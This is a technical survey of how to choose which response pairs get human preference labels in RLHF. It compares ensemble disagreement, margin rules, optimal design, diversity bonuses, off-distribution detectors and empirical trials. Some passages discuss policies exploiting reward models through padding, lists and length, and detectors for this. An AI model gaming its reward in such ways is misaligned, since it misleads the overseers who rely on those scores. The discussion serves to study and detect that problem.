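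*RewardUQ* gives indirect evidence of how much depends on the shared language model. Methods that freeze this model did much better when it had already been tuned as a reward model. When they started from a general-purpose model, they did worse than adapters and dropout, which also train the language model. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the paper attributes to overconfidence. *RewardUQ* did not test whether better uncertainty estimates lead to better choices of which comparisons to label.

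A developer can look for shared errors in the audit sample. *RewardUQ* counts a prediction as confident when the plausible ranges for the two responses' scores do not overlap, and checks how many confident predictions are wrong. Suppose the ensemble's predictions are confident for 200 of the 500 audit pairs, and on those pairs it gives the higher-scoring response an average 90% probability of being preferred. People should then prefer the lower-scoring response in about 20 pairs. If they prefer it in 50, the models share an error that their disagreement did not reveal, and the developer can read those 50 pairs to find out what it is.

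Reward models built on different language models probably share fewer errors, but they take more compute to run and are still trained on the same labels. Measuring how far a response is from the labelled ones can reveal some errors that don't show up as disagreement.

### Small margins or large ones

Some rules need only one reward model because they rank pairs by predicted margin. This is the difference between the scores the model gives the two responses. Researchers disagree about whether pairs with small margins or large ones are worth labelling.

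The argument for choosing pairs with small margins between their scores is that a label adds little when the reward model can already predict it confidently. For a single reward model, choosing the smallest margin is the same as choosing the highest entropy, since a margin of zero means a 50–50 prediction. Yang and colleagues applied this rule by selecting the two responses with the closest scores out of eight.

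Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, refine it by looking at the uncertainty of the margin as well as its size. Suppose the reward model estimates one pair's margin at 3 ± 2 and another's at 0.3 ± 0.6. The first estimate is less precise, but its whole range lies above zero, so the winner is already clear. The second range runs from −0.3 to 0.9, so either response could be better. Zhao and Jun would label the second pair. Their ideal allocation of labels minimises the worst value, over all pairs, of

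$$\frac{\text{width of the range for the margin}}{|\text{true margin}|}$$

The developer doesn't know the true margins, so a practical version has to use estimates.

The rule makes sense if the aim is to predict the winner of every pair. Zhao and Jun defend that aim by arguing that training needs the full order, and that a reward model which finds the best of three responses may still rank the other two wrongly. But close pairs need many labels to settle. The width shrinks with the square root of the number of relevant labels, so a margin of 0.1 takes about 100 times as many as a margin of 1. Their theory also assumes that no two responses are exactly tied. Which of two almost equally good responses wins may matter little for training a policy.

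Muldrew and colleagues instead choose the pairs with the largest margins. They train with DPO, in which each label's effect on the policy is proportional to the chance of winning that the model gave the losing response. If the model gives one response a 95% chance of winning, a label that contradicts this prediction gets a weight of 0.95, while a label that confirms it gets 0.05. They intend the rule to find and correct confident mistakes, especially early in training, when the model makes many.

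This argument depends heavily on how often the model is wrong. On a pair with no margin, the weight is 0.5 whichever response wins. If the model is right on 95% of the pairs where it is 95% confident, their average weight is only 0.09, and it reaches 0.5 only if the model is wrong about half of them. However, a label's effect is its weight multiplied by a term that depends on how differently the two responses change the policy's parameters, and that term may be larger for very different responses. One confident mistake may also do more harm in training than many misjudged near-ties.

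Muldrew and colleagues try to improve the odds by first keeping the prompts on which the policy's own responses are least predictable. They call this measure predictive entropy too, but it is the entropy of the responses the policy might write, not of the answer a person might give. They estimate it by sampling $N$ responses and averaging their log-probabilities:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ln P(y_n\mid x)$$

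Longer responses have lower total probabilities, so this step may favour prompts that call for long answers.

Melikidze and colleagues prefer large margins for a different reason. They build on the delta learning hypothesis, which is that the difference in quality between two training responses matters more than the quality of either one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, labelers would prefer the better response 55% of the time at a margin of 0.2 and 97% of the time at a margin of 3.5. At the smaller margin, nearly half the labels would train the policy to imitate the worse response.

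DeltaUCB and Double Reverse Thompson Sampling both use an ensemble of reward models to set a lower and an upper limit on each response's score. DeltaUCB chooses the pair whose scores could differ most within these limits, in practice the response with the highest upper limit and the one with the lowest lower limit. Double Reverse Thompson Sampling draws a random score within each response's limits and chooses the response with the highest draw, then draws again and chooses the one with the lowest. The randomness lets it occasionally choose responses whose scores are uncertain.

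The rules can pick quite different pairs from the same candidates. Suppose a prompt has four responses.

| Response | Estimated score | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | −1.5 | −1.7 | −1.3 |

InfoMax, which Melikidze and colleagues include for comparison, chooses the pair whose predicted probability has the widest range, so it resembles selection by ensemble disagreement.

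| Rule | Pair chosen | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest margin | 1 and 2 | The scores differ by only 0.2 |
| InfoMax | 2 and 3 | Response 2's chance of winning could be anywhere from 38% to 96% |
| Largest margin | 1 and 4 | The scores differ by 3.5 |
| DeltaUCB | 1 and 4 | Response 1 has the highest upper limit and response 4 the lowest lower limit |

Double Reverse Thompson Sampling would also usually choose responses 1 and 4. Zhao and Jun's criterion would exclude every pair containing response 4, because it loses to the other three under even the most cautious estimate.

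The choice depends partly on what the labels are for. Labels on responses 1 and 2, or on 2 and 3, can improve a reward model where it is weak. A label on responses 1 and 4 will probably match the reward model's prediction, but DPO also trains the policy directly on the labeled pair, and this pair has a clear contrast.

The source of the responses also matters. Melikidze and colleagues used responses from thirty models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, so many of the gaps in quality were real. They also had an AI judge score each response separately. In the running example, both responses come from the same policy and are probably closer in quality, so a large predicted margin is more likely to be an error in the reward model. Finding such errors is useful, and it is why Muldrew and colleagues chose large margins, but Melikidze and colleagues chose them for a different reason.

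### Optimal design

A third approach comes from the statistics of experimental design, which asks which measurements would pin down a model's parameters most precisely. Shen and colleagues apply it to the last layer of the reward model. Let $x_i$ be the difference between the features of the two responses in pair $i$, and $p_i$ the predicted probability that the first one wins. If the score is a weighted sum of the features, the Fisher information in a set of labels is

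$$\mathcal I=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i x_i^{\top}$$

The inverse of the Fisher information matrix $\mathcal I$ approximates the covariance of the estimated weights. A D-optimal design is the set of pairs that maximizes the determinant of $\mathcal I$, which makes the region of plausible weights as small as possible. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' stopping rule used a similar determinant, but without the factor $p_i(1-p_i)$.

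That factor is largest for a 50–50 prediction, while $x_i x_i^{\top}$ is largest when the responses are very different, and these two conditions conflict. If the responses differ in only one feature, a bigger difference in that feature also means a bigger margin, which moves the prediction away from 50–50. The information per label in this case is as follows, in relative units.

| Predicted margin | Chance that the favourite wins | Information |
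|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.17 |

With a single feature, the best pair has a prediction somewhere between 50–50 and certainty. With many features, a pair can have both a prediction near 50–50 and large feature differences if those differences cancel out, for example when one response is more accurate and the other much clearer. Two almost identical responses also give a prediction near 50–50, but comparing them provides almost no information because their feature difference, $x_i$, is close to zero. The entropy rule would treat both pairs alike.

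Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, adapt the idea to DPO, which has no separate reward model. In place of features they use gradients, which show how each of the policy's parameters would have to change to raise a response's score. With $x$ as the difference between the two responses' gradients, and $V$ as the sum of $xx^{\top}$ over the pairs already selected, they choose the pair with the largest value of

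$$\sqrt{x^{\top}V^{-1}x}$$

A pair scores highly if it would move the policy in a direction that earlier labels did not cover. Lin and colleagues argue that different policies need different labels, so the policy being trained should determine which pairs are labeled.

Gradients need more processing than features. A gradient has as many entries as there are parameters, so Lin and colleagues compute it only for low-rank adapters and then compress it by random projection, for example to 8,192 numbers. They also scale every gradient to the same norm, because longer responses tend to have smaller gradients and the rule would otherwise favour short responses.

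Optimal design is closely related to ensemble disagreement. For a linear reward model with the same noise on every label, $x^{\top}V^{-1}x$ is proportional to the variance of the predicted margin across all the weights that fit the labels, which is what a very large ensemble of linear heads would measure. Both methods therefore miss any quality that the features leave out.

Zhao and Jun object that such designs consider only how uncertain a margin is, not whether the winner is already clear, so the designs would use a label on the pair at 3 ± 2. This objection applies fully to Lin and colleagues' rule, but less to Shen and colleagues', where the factor $p(1-p)$ falls from 0.25 for a 50–50 pair to 0.01 for a 99–1 pair. However, this factor depends on the reward model's confidence, so it also steers labels away from pairs that the model gets confidently wrong.

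### Avoiding near-duplicates

All these scores rate each pair separately, so the highest-scoring pairs often repeat the same question. If the reward models disagree about one request for an apology email, they probably disagree about similar requests too. When Melo and colleagues selected batches by information gain alone, from a pool that had several pairs for most prompts, only about 70% of the prompts in each batch were distinct.

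A repeated pair adds less information than its individual score. If a batch contains pair B and an exact copy, each has an information gain of 0.32 bits, but the two labels together provide 0.53 bits, so the copy adds only about 0.2. Another pair with a gain of 0.25 bits that tests something unrelated would be a better choice.

In principle, the developer could calculate the joint information gain for every possible batch. BatchBALD, a method that Shen and colleagues tested, is based on this idea. But a batch of 20 comparisons has about a million possible combinations of answers, and there are far more possible batches than that, so developers use shortcuts.

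The simplest way to avoid redundant pairs in a batch is to allow one pair per prompt, as Melikidze and colleagues do. This removes exact repeats but not different prompts with nearly the same request. Small batches also help, because retraining after each one lowers the reward models' disagreement on pairs like those just labelled. At 2,500 labels a week, a batch of 600 takes little more than a working day, and retraining a few small heads overnight takes little compute.

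Lin and colleagues build the batch one pair at a time and update $V$ after each choice. The update needs no new labels because $V$ does not depend on the answers. Suppose there are two features, length and accuracy, and after earlier labeling $V$ is 12 for length and 1 for accuracy. One candidate pair differs by 3 in length, and two others each differ by 1 in accuracy. The squared scores are 9/12 = 0.75 for the length pair and 1 for each accuracy pair. After the developer picks one accuracy pair, $V$ for accuracy rises to 2 and the other accuracy pair's score drops to 0.5, so the length pair is now the best choice. Without the update, the developer would have picked both accuracy pairs before the length pair.

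Melo and colleagues add a bonus for variety to the information gain:

$$\text{information gain}+\beta\times\text{entropy of the selected prompts}$$

The entropy is higher when the selected prompts are spread more widely among the features. Adding a prompt to the batch lowers the bonus for its neighbours, while the information gains stay the same until the next retraining. With this bonus, almost every batch consisted entirely of different prompts. Setting the constant $\beta$ too high would favour prompts just for being odd, and Melo and colleagues warn that nonsense can score well.

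The developer can also draw pairs at random, giving higher-scoring pairs a higher chance of selection, instead of taking only the top-scoring ones. This breaks up clusters of similar pairs and lets the developer apply inverse-probability weighting to the labels afterwards.

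## Finding outputs unlike those already labelled

Ensemble disagreement misses any error that all the reward models share. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) trained policies against ensembles of five reward models, each built on a separately pretrained language model. In the labelled data for a helpfulness task, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses contained lists, so the labels gave no obvious reason to favour them. After training, about half of the policy's answers contained lists. On a summarising task, training doubled the length of the summaries.

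According to the paper, ensembles estimate uncertainty well when a prediction is close to 50–50 but underestimate it when outputs are far from the training data. Policy training pushes outputs into areas where every reward model in the ensemble extrapolates in the same wrong way.

A developer therefore needs a second detector that measures how much an output differs from the labelled ones, regardless of what the reward models predict. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed detecting unfamiliar inputs so that the system could defer to a person. Such detectors need no human labels, so a developer can run them on every candidate output.

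### Distance to the labelled responses

The simplest measures use the reward model's features, the list of numbers that it computes from each response. Let $z$ be the features of a new response and $z_i$ those of labelled response $i$. The nearest-neighbour distance is

$$d(z)=\min_i \lVert z-z_i\rVert$$

In round two of the running example, the 24,000 candidate pairs contain 48,000 responses and the 7,200 labelled pairs contain 14,400. Comparing each candidate response with each labelled one means calculating about 700 million distances, which a GPU can do in seconds.

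Plain distance ignores how features vary together. Mahalanobis distance takes this into account:

$$D_M(z)=\sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the labelled responses' features and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix. Suppose there are only two features, length and detail, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Longer labelled responses usually contain more detail, so suppose the correlation between the two is 0.9.

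| Response | Length | Detail | Plain distance from the average | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and detailed | 2 | 2 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Long and padded | 2 | −2 | 2.8 | 8.9 |

If the features are normally distributed, the squared Mahalanobis distance follows a chi-squared distribution. With two features, only 1% of ordinary responses would have a squared distance above 9.2. The detailed response has a squared distance of 4.2, and the padded one has 80. But real reward models have thousands of features. With 4,096, the covariance matrix has more than 8 million distinct entries to estimate from 14,400 responses, so the developer would usually compress the features first.

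Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply a related measure to pairs. They take features from a frozen language model, compress them with a fixed random projection, and let $\psi$ be the difference between the two responses. The score is $\sqrt{\psi^{\top}V^{-1}\psi}$ with $V=\lambda I+\sum\psi\psi^{\top}$, much the same formula that Lin and colleagues apply to gradients. After $n$ labels the score is roughly a Mahalanobis distance divided by $\sqrt n$, so it falls as labels accumulate. Adding a comparison does not require inverting $V$ again, because

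$$V_{\text{new}}^{-1}=V^{-1}-\frac{V^{-1}\psi\psi^{\top}V^{-1}}{1+\psi^{\top}V^{-1}\psi}$$

With 512 compressed features, this takes about half a million multiplications per label, which is negligible. Zhang and colleagues use the score as a bonus in policy training to encourage responses that past comparisons cover poorly, but a developer could also use it to choose what to label.

A reward model can also have a sense of distance built in. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, replace the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes less certain further from its training data. For a pair with features $\phi$, the uncertainty is

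$$u=\sqrt{1+\lambda\,\phi^{\top}S\,\phi},\qquad S=\Big(\tau I+\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\phi_i\phi_i^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

The sum runs over the labelled pairs, $p_i$ is the predicted probability for pair $i$, and $\lambda$ and $\tau$ are constants. Xu and colleagues divide the predicted margin by $u$, so a margin of 2 gives the higher-scoring output an 88% chance of being preferred if $u$ is 1, but only 62% if $u$ is 4. The method needs one model and one pass per pair, plus a pass over the labelled data after training to compute $S$.

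### How common an output has become

A distance shows how unusual a response is, but not how often the policy writes responses like it. To find that out, the developer can train a small classifier to tell the current policy's responses from the labelled ones, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives a response a probability $c$ of being new, then

$$w=\frac{c}{1-c}$$

estimates how many times as common such responses are now as they were in the labelled data. Suppose padded answers made up 0.5% of the labelled responses and make up 30% of the current ones. Their ratio is 60. A garbled answer that turns up once in 10,000 responses in both sets has a ratio of 1, although its nearest-neighbour distance might be the largest of all.

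Training the classifier on saved features takes little compute, but it has to score responses it was not trained on. It will pick up differences that nobody cares about, such as a new habit of opening with a greeting. If it cannot do better than 50% on held-out responses, the features show no change worth pursuing.

The average ratio $w$ over the current outputs helps to show how much the change could matter. Tang and colleagues prove a limit on the error in the policy's average score that is proportional to $C$, the square root of this average. $C^2$ also equals one plus the chi-squared divergence between the current outputs and the labelled ones. In the example with padded answers, the average is about 18.5 and $C$ is 4.3, so the limit is 4.3 times what it would be without the change. In practice, a few very large ratios dominate the average, which makes the estimate rough.

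The policy's own probabilities give another measure. For a response $y$ to prompt $x$, the developer computes

$$\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that produced the labelled responses. A response that is now 20 times as likely gets a value of 3.0. The average over the current policy's responses is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It costs one extra pass through the old policy, and reinforcement learning already includes that pass if the old policy is the reference copy. When the labels come from several rounds, Tang and colleagues use a mixture of the old policies in the denominator.

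The developer should measure divergence from the policies that produced the labels, not from the starting model. In the simulation by Wolf and colleagues, reward models became more robust as they learned from later policies' outputs, so distance from the starting model is probably a poorer guide to risk in later rounds. Divergence also increases with any change of wording, even a harmless one, and adds up over the length of a response.

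### How well the detectors predict errors

Reward models can be right about unfamiliar outputs. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a reward model trained on English summaries by translating the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German.

| What they translated | Accuracy | Chance of ranking a translated example as more unusual than an original |
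|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.3% | – |
| Prompts | 70.3% | 63% |
| Responses | 65.7% | 73% |
| Both | 64.4% | 77% |

The last column shows results for a simple detector called the energy score, $-\ln(e^{r_0}+e^{r_1})$, where $r_0$ and $r_1$ are the two responses' scores. Even if a detector identified translated responses perfectly, labelling them would reveal only 34 reward model errors per 100 labels, compared with 28 for ordinary pairs, so most labels would still confirm the model's predictions.

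The energy score requires no extra computation, but it is a poor choice for RLHF because it treats outputs with high reward scores as familiar. A policy that exploits the reward model gets high reward scores, so its outputs would look familiar.

LeVine and colleagues also corrupted the text by inserting, deleting and replacing words at random. When they corrupted the responses lightly, the reward model's accuracy fell faster than its confidence, but heavy corruption lowered its confidence too. The reward model was therefore most overconfident about responses that were only somewhat unusual, which are also the hardest to detect.

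More elaborate detectors do predict errors, but not reliably. Xu and colleagues found that, on two public benchmarks, accuracy fell as their uncertainty score rose. The relationship was highly statistically significant, but with thousands of pairs even a weak one would be. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) compared several older methods on three preference datasets. These methods generally beat random selection at identifying predictions the developer could trust, but the results varied by dataset and measure.

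In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) used Mahalanobis distance to measure how far a policy's responses were from the starting model's, across four language models and fifteen datasets. Normal responses stayed close, while those that exploited the reward model were far away. The share of responses beyond the 1% threshold was low early in training and then rose sharply, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training.

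That success depended on an unusual reward model, trained to discard information that doesn't help predict preferences. In a standard reward model, outliers did not reliably correspond to exploitation. Plain distance and cosine similarity failed even in the specially trained model. GPT-4 decided which responses counted as exploitation using a list of known habits, such as excessive caution and repetition, so the experiment does not show whether the method would catch a new habit.

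Because the evidence is mixed, a developer should test a detector on the audit sample before using labels on the outputs it selects. The detector is useful if the reward model agrees with people less often on the quarter of the 500 pairs that the detector rates most unusual than on the rest. The gap in agreement has to be about 9 percentage points to stand out from chance in one round, or about 5 with four rounds pooled.

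### Labels that the policy cannot use

An output may be unusual because the policy has just learned to write it, or because it is an accident or a leftover from earlier training that will not recur. Labelling the second kind improves the reward model on outputs the policy will not produce again. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes such labelling queries as wasteful and recommends favouring the current policy's behaviour.

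In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) studied how to choose clips for people to compare in simulated control tasks. Many methods for these tasks choose the clips from a store of the agent's past behaviour. In a small demonstration with eight labels in total, an agent had to cross a square to reach a goal. Clips chosen from the store at random or by ensemble disagreement mostly showed places that the current policy no longer visited. Choosing only recent clips led to much better performance.

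The researchers then tested their own method, QPA, on six walking and running tasks and three robot-arm tasks, with a simulated annotator and five runs of each. In most tasks, QPA picked clips at random from the latest 10 attempts. The comparison method, PEBBLE, picked clips from a longer history based on how much three reward models disagreed about them. The table gives average final scores, including those of an agent trained on the true reward for reference.

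| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | QPA | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, walking | 100 | 389 | 803 | 949 |
| Cheetah, running | 100 | 521 | 653 | 812 |
| Four-legged robot, running | 1,000 | 410 | 496 | 660 |
| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 385 | 467 | 503 |
| Robot arm, opening a door | 3,000 | 80% | 84% | 100% |

QPA performed best in all 15 combinations of task and label count that Hu and colleagues report. But the standard deviations were often above 100 points, so only its lead on the walker task is clearly larger than chance would explain.

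Choosing recent clips accounts for only part of QPA's gain. QPA also trains the agent more heavily on recent experience and cuts each labelled clip into many shorter ones. But when Hu and colleagues added only the recent-clip rule to PEBBLE, performance improved considerably on the three tasks they tried. QPA did worse when 20% or 50% of its clips came from the full history. In a small test with 100 labels from two people, QPA again did better than PEBBLE.

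Their theoretical argument is that only errors on the policy's own path affect its training. If the reward model's average error there is $\epsilon$, the average error in the estimated long-run value of the policy's actions is at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}+\alpha$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards and $\alpha$ is the error from estimating the value itself. Errors in places the policy does not visit do not appear in the formula.

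Hu and colleagues note that methods which take every clip from the current policy avoid the problem. A language model developer who samples both responses from the current policy therefore mostly avoids it too. The problem returns if candidates come from other models or earlier rounds, or if the selection rule favours outputs the policy produced by accident.

Language models also need a qualification to Hu and colleagues' advice, because reinforcement learning can make a rare response common. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the ideal result of training is a policy that writes each response with probability proportional to

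$$\pi(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi$ is the reference copy from which the penalty measures movement. If a kind of response makes up 0.5% of that model's output and scores $3\beta$ above everything else, training would raise its share to about 9%. A rare response with a high score is therefore worth a label even though the current policy seldom writes it. A rare response with a low score usually is not, because training will make it rarer still.

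*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes DUO, a selection rule that chooses pairs for informativeness, variety and closeness to the current policy.

### New topics and languages

Prompts can also differ from those in the labelled data. Translating the prompts lowered the accuracy of LeVine and colleagues' reward model by only two points, but new prompts usually bring new responses. Translation also leaves the subject matter unchanged, so a move from travel questions to medical ones may lower accuracy more.

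The detector was worst at recognising unfamiliar prompts. A more reliable method is for the developer to count prompts by topic, language and task, then compare each category's share of the labels with its share of current user prompts.

Suppose 72 of the first 7,200 labels (1%) are for medical questions, which now make up 20% of prompts. Tang and colleagues' prompt factor is then about 2.2, and the table shows how it falls as the developer adds medical labels.

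| Medical labels added | Medical share of all labels | Prompt factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2.2 |
| 200 | 3.7% | 1.3 |
| 400 | 6.2% | 1.15 |
| 1,710 | 20% | 1.0 |

The first few hundred labels bring most of the benefit, so the developer does not need to match each category's new share exactly. A category in which bad answers are dangerous may still deserve more than a proportional number of labels.

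Within a category, the developer can label one comparison on each of many prompts or several comparisons on each of a few. Tang and colleagues analyse a similar choice for responses that a reward model scores. With $n$ prompts and $K$ responses to each, the sampling error is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{nK}}$$

If the total $nK$ is fixed, one response per prompt is best, because extra responses cannot make up for prompts that are missing. If a new prompt has a cost of its own, their rule is

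$$K=\left(\frac{\text{cost of a new prompt}}{\text{cost of each response}}\right)^{2/3}$$

with a minimum of 1. The analysis does not cover human labels, but the same reasoning probably applies to reading time. If an annotator needs four minutes to read a long document and one minute for each comparison, the rule gives 2.5, so two or three comparisons per document would be sensible. For short questions, one is enough.

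### Typical examples first, uncertain ones later

Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, found that it is best to label typical examples when labels are few and unusual ones when labels are plentiful. They measure how typical an example is by the inverse of its average distance to its nearest neighbours. Their method for small budgets groups the examples by similarity and picks the most typical one from each of the largest groups that have no label yet.

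*Uncertainty Herding* (2025) combines the two strategies in one formula. It chooses a set $A$ of examples to maximise

$$\sum_x U(x)\,\max_{a\in A} k(x,a)$$

where $U(x)$ is the model's uncertainty about example $x$ and $k(x,a)$ is the similarity between $x$ and a labelled example $a$. As labels accumulate, the method narrows the range within which two examples count as similar.

Suppose there are 100 ordinary pairs with an uncertainty of 0.2 each and 10 unusual ones with 0.8 each. At first, one label covers a whole group, so labelling an ordinary pair is worth 100 × 0.2 = 20 and labelling an unusual pair is worth 10 × 0.8 = 8. Later, a label covers only its own pair, so the values become 0.2 and 0.8, and the unusual pair is the better choice.

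Both papers concern classification, mainly of images, so they do not show when to make the change for preference labels. A reward model built on a pretrained language model may reach that point early. The right time may also differ by topic. A developer who enters round two with 7,200 labels, only 72 of them on medicine, would still do best to start with typical medical questions.

### Dividing one round's labels

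In the running example, the first round has 7,200 labels and each later round at least 2,400. One reasonable division is as follows.

| How the developer picks pairs | Round one | Round two | Round four |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 5,400 | 1,200 | 960 |
| By ensemble disagreement | 1,800 | 720 | 840 |
| Off-distribution | 0 | 480 | 600 |

These numbers are a judgement, since none of the experiments above compared such divisions. Most picks are random at first because random picks are mostly typical and because disagreement between the reward models means little until they have been trained on some labels. Round one needs no off-distribution picks because the same policy writes every response. The random share stays large in later rounds because it can catch outputs that both detectors miss. It also supplies the random labels that the developer needs to estimate how fast old labels become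 less useful.

For the 480 off-distribution labels in round two, the developer could proceed like this:

1. **Find what has become common.** Run the classifier on the 24,000 candidate pairs and keep those with a response whose kind is at least five times as common now as in the labelled data. Add unusual responses that are still rare but have very high scores.
2. **Group them.** Sort these responses into about 24 groups by their features, and pick 20 from each.
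3. **Choose a familiar opponent.** Pair each response with an earlier policy's response to the same prompt. If both answers were padded, the label could not show whether people dislike padding.
4. **Look for surprises.** Suppose the reward model gives its favourites in a group a 90% chance of winning. People should then contradict it about twice in 20 comparisons. Six or more contradictions would happen by chance only about 1% of the time, so such a group deserves more labels from the disagreement share.

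Step 3 differs slightly from sampling both responses from the current policy, but the comparison is still relevant to what that policy writes. Zhang and colleagues do something similar in their training method, which takes one response from the current policy and the other from a periodically updated copy.

When the labels arrive, the developer can check how often they contradict the reward model that was in use when the pairs were chosen. If labels on the off-distribution pairs contradict it no more often than labels on the random pairs, the detector is probably finding novelty that doesn't make the reward model less accurate, and the next round's labels would be better used on random pairs. With 480 labels in one group and 1,200 in the other, a difference of about 5 percentage points is large enough to distinguish from chance.

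## Whether targeted selection beats random selection

Under the division above, by round four 60% of the labels go to pairs picked by a rule. This is worthwhile only if those labels improve the model more than labels on random pairs would. The direct test is to train two copies of a model on the same number of labels, one using randomly drawn pairs and the other using pairs picked by a rule, and see which does better. At least eight research groups have run a version of this test on preference labels. Four report clear gains from selection, and the other four found either no gain or gains in some settings and losses in others.

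### Offline, periodic and online collection

The largest reported saving comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that compares four methods by training a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the paper's own method matched what conventional training achieved with 200,000. The labels came from a simulated annotator, a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback.

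| Method | Who writes the responses | Which pair gets a label | When the policy changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | A random pair | Once all the labels are in |
| Periodic | The latest policy | A random pair | Every 25,600 labels |
| Online | The latest policy | Two of 16 responses, at random | Every 64 labels |
| Online with selection | The latest policy | The two of 16 responses on which 100 reward model heads disagree most | Every 64 labels |

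The tenfold saving comes from comparing the last row with the first, so it includes the benefit of labelling an up-to-date policy's responses. Only comparing the last two rows isolates the effect of selection. Asghari and colleagues write that online learning and selection each bring enormous gains, but they quantify only the combined gain.

Even the step from offline to online involves more than fresher labels. Earlier online methods tended to improve for a while and then collapse. To prevent this, the researchers changed the signal that trains the policy. Each response gets

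$$p-\tfrac12+\epsilon$$

where $p$ is the predicted chance that it beats the other response and $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant, which they call an affirmative nudge. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier checkpoint also dealt with the collapse, but gave a weaker policy. The online policy also trains on pairs that nobody has labelled, by comparing the highest- and lowest-scoring of its 16 responses.

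The running example's four rounds of about 4,500 labels fall between the periodic and fully online methods. With 18,000 labels, the periodic method would never reach its second round, so it would be the same as the offline method. Fully online training would update the policy every 64 labels, which a team supplying 2,500 labels a week produces in about an hour. Annotators would have to wait each working hour for the updated policy's responses, and there would be little time to check the labels.

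Examples in the paper suggest why choosing pairs might help. One prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The pair of responses with the least disagreement was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing, while the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral." When one policy writes both responses, many random pairs probably differ only in wording, and a label on such a pair is nearly worthless. The saving from skipping these pairs depends on how common they are. If half of all random pairs are worthless, skipping them doubles the average value of a label. A tenfold saving would require nine in ten to be worthless.

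Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold saving at one million labels. This is an extrapolation. They fit each method's win rate after $n$ labels with the curve

$$w(n)=1-\tfrac12\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants, and then extend the curves. If the selecting method has exponent $b_1$ and the offline one $b_2$, the saving grows in proportion to $n^{\,b_1/b_2-1}$. Going from a saving of 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million requires $b_1$ to be about 2.2 times $b_2$. If the true ratio were 1.8, the saving at a million labels would be about 230, and if it were 2.5, about 3,500. The offline curve would also have to hold up to a billion labels, and the experiment had 200,000 training prompts with one label each.

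### Wide gaps, narrow gaps and disagreement

The other favourable trials compare selection with random choice more directly, but they favour different rules.

Melikidze and colleagues had thirty language models answer each prompt and an AI judge label one pair of answers per prompt. They used each set of labels to train both a policy, with DPO, and a reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model, which scored 0.506 on average across four policy benchmarks and 0.290 on the reward model benchmark. The researchers treat differences below 0.008 in the policy average and 0.02 on the reward model benchmark as noise.

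| How the pair is chosen | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax (widest range of predictions) | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Reverse Thompson Sampling | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Always a large and a small Qwen model, with no labels | +0.137 | +0.100 |

The two rules that select for a wide gap in quality beat random choice on both measures. With 5,000 to 10,000 labels, they produced better policies than random choice with 60,000, a reported saving of up to five sixths. For reward models, the saving was only about a third, since the rules needed 40,000 labels to match the full set.

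InfoMax, the rule closest to ensemble disagreement, produced a worse policy than random selection. Its lead on the reward model benchmark is slightly smaller than the noise. A developer who picks pairs by disagreement may therefore get a slightly better reward model, but should not train the policy directly on those pairs.

The last row of the table suggests that the policies improved because DPO benefited from a clear contrast between good and bad answers, and that it hardly mattered whether the labels provided new information. The method in that row always treats the answer from a 32-billion-parameter model as better than the answer from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, without asking a judge. It produced the best policy of all and by far the worst reward model. More than half of the two wide-gap rules' lead over random choice also comes from a single benchmark, AlpacaEval 2. Random choice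 did remarkably well with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, but only with large datasets.

Yang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about gaps. Their candidates were eight responses from a single policy. In every comparison, the pairs with the smallest predicted margin trained a better model than random pairs, and the pairs with the largest margin trained a worse one. They also ranked pairs across all instructions and found that adding the 5,000 with the largest margins to the other 15,000 lowered the win rate.

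Their accuracy figures help explain this. The policy's ranking agreed with the simulated annotator on 54–55% of pairs in the small-margin sets and 61–63% in the large-margin sets. A hundred labels therefore corrected the policy about 45 times on small-margin pairs and 37 to 39 times on large-margin pairs.

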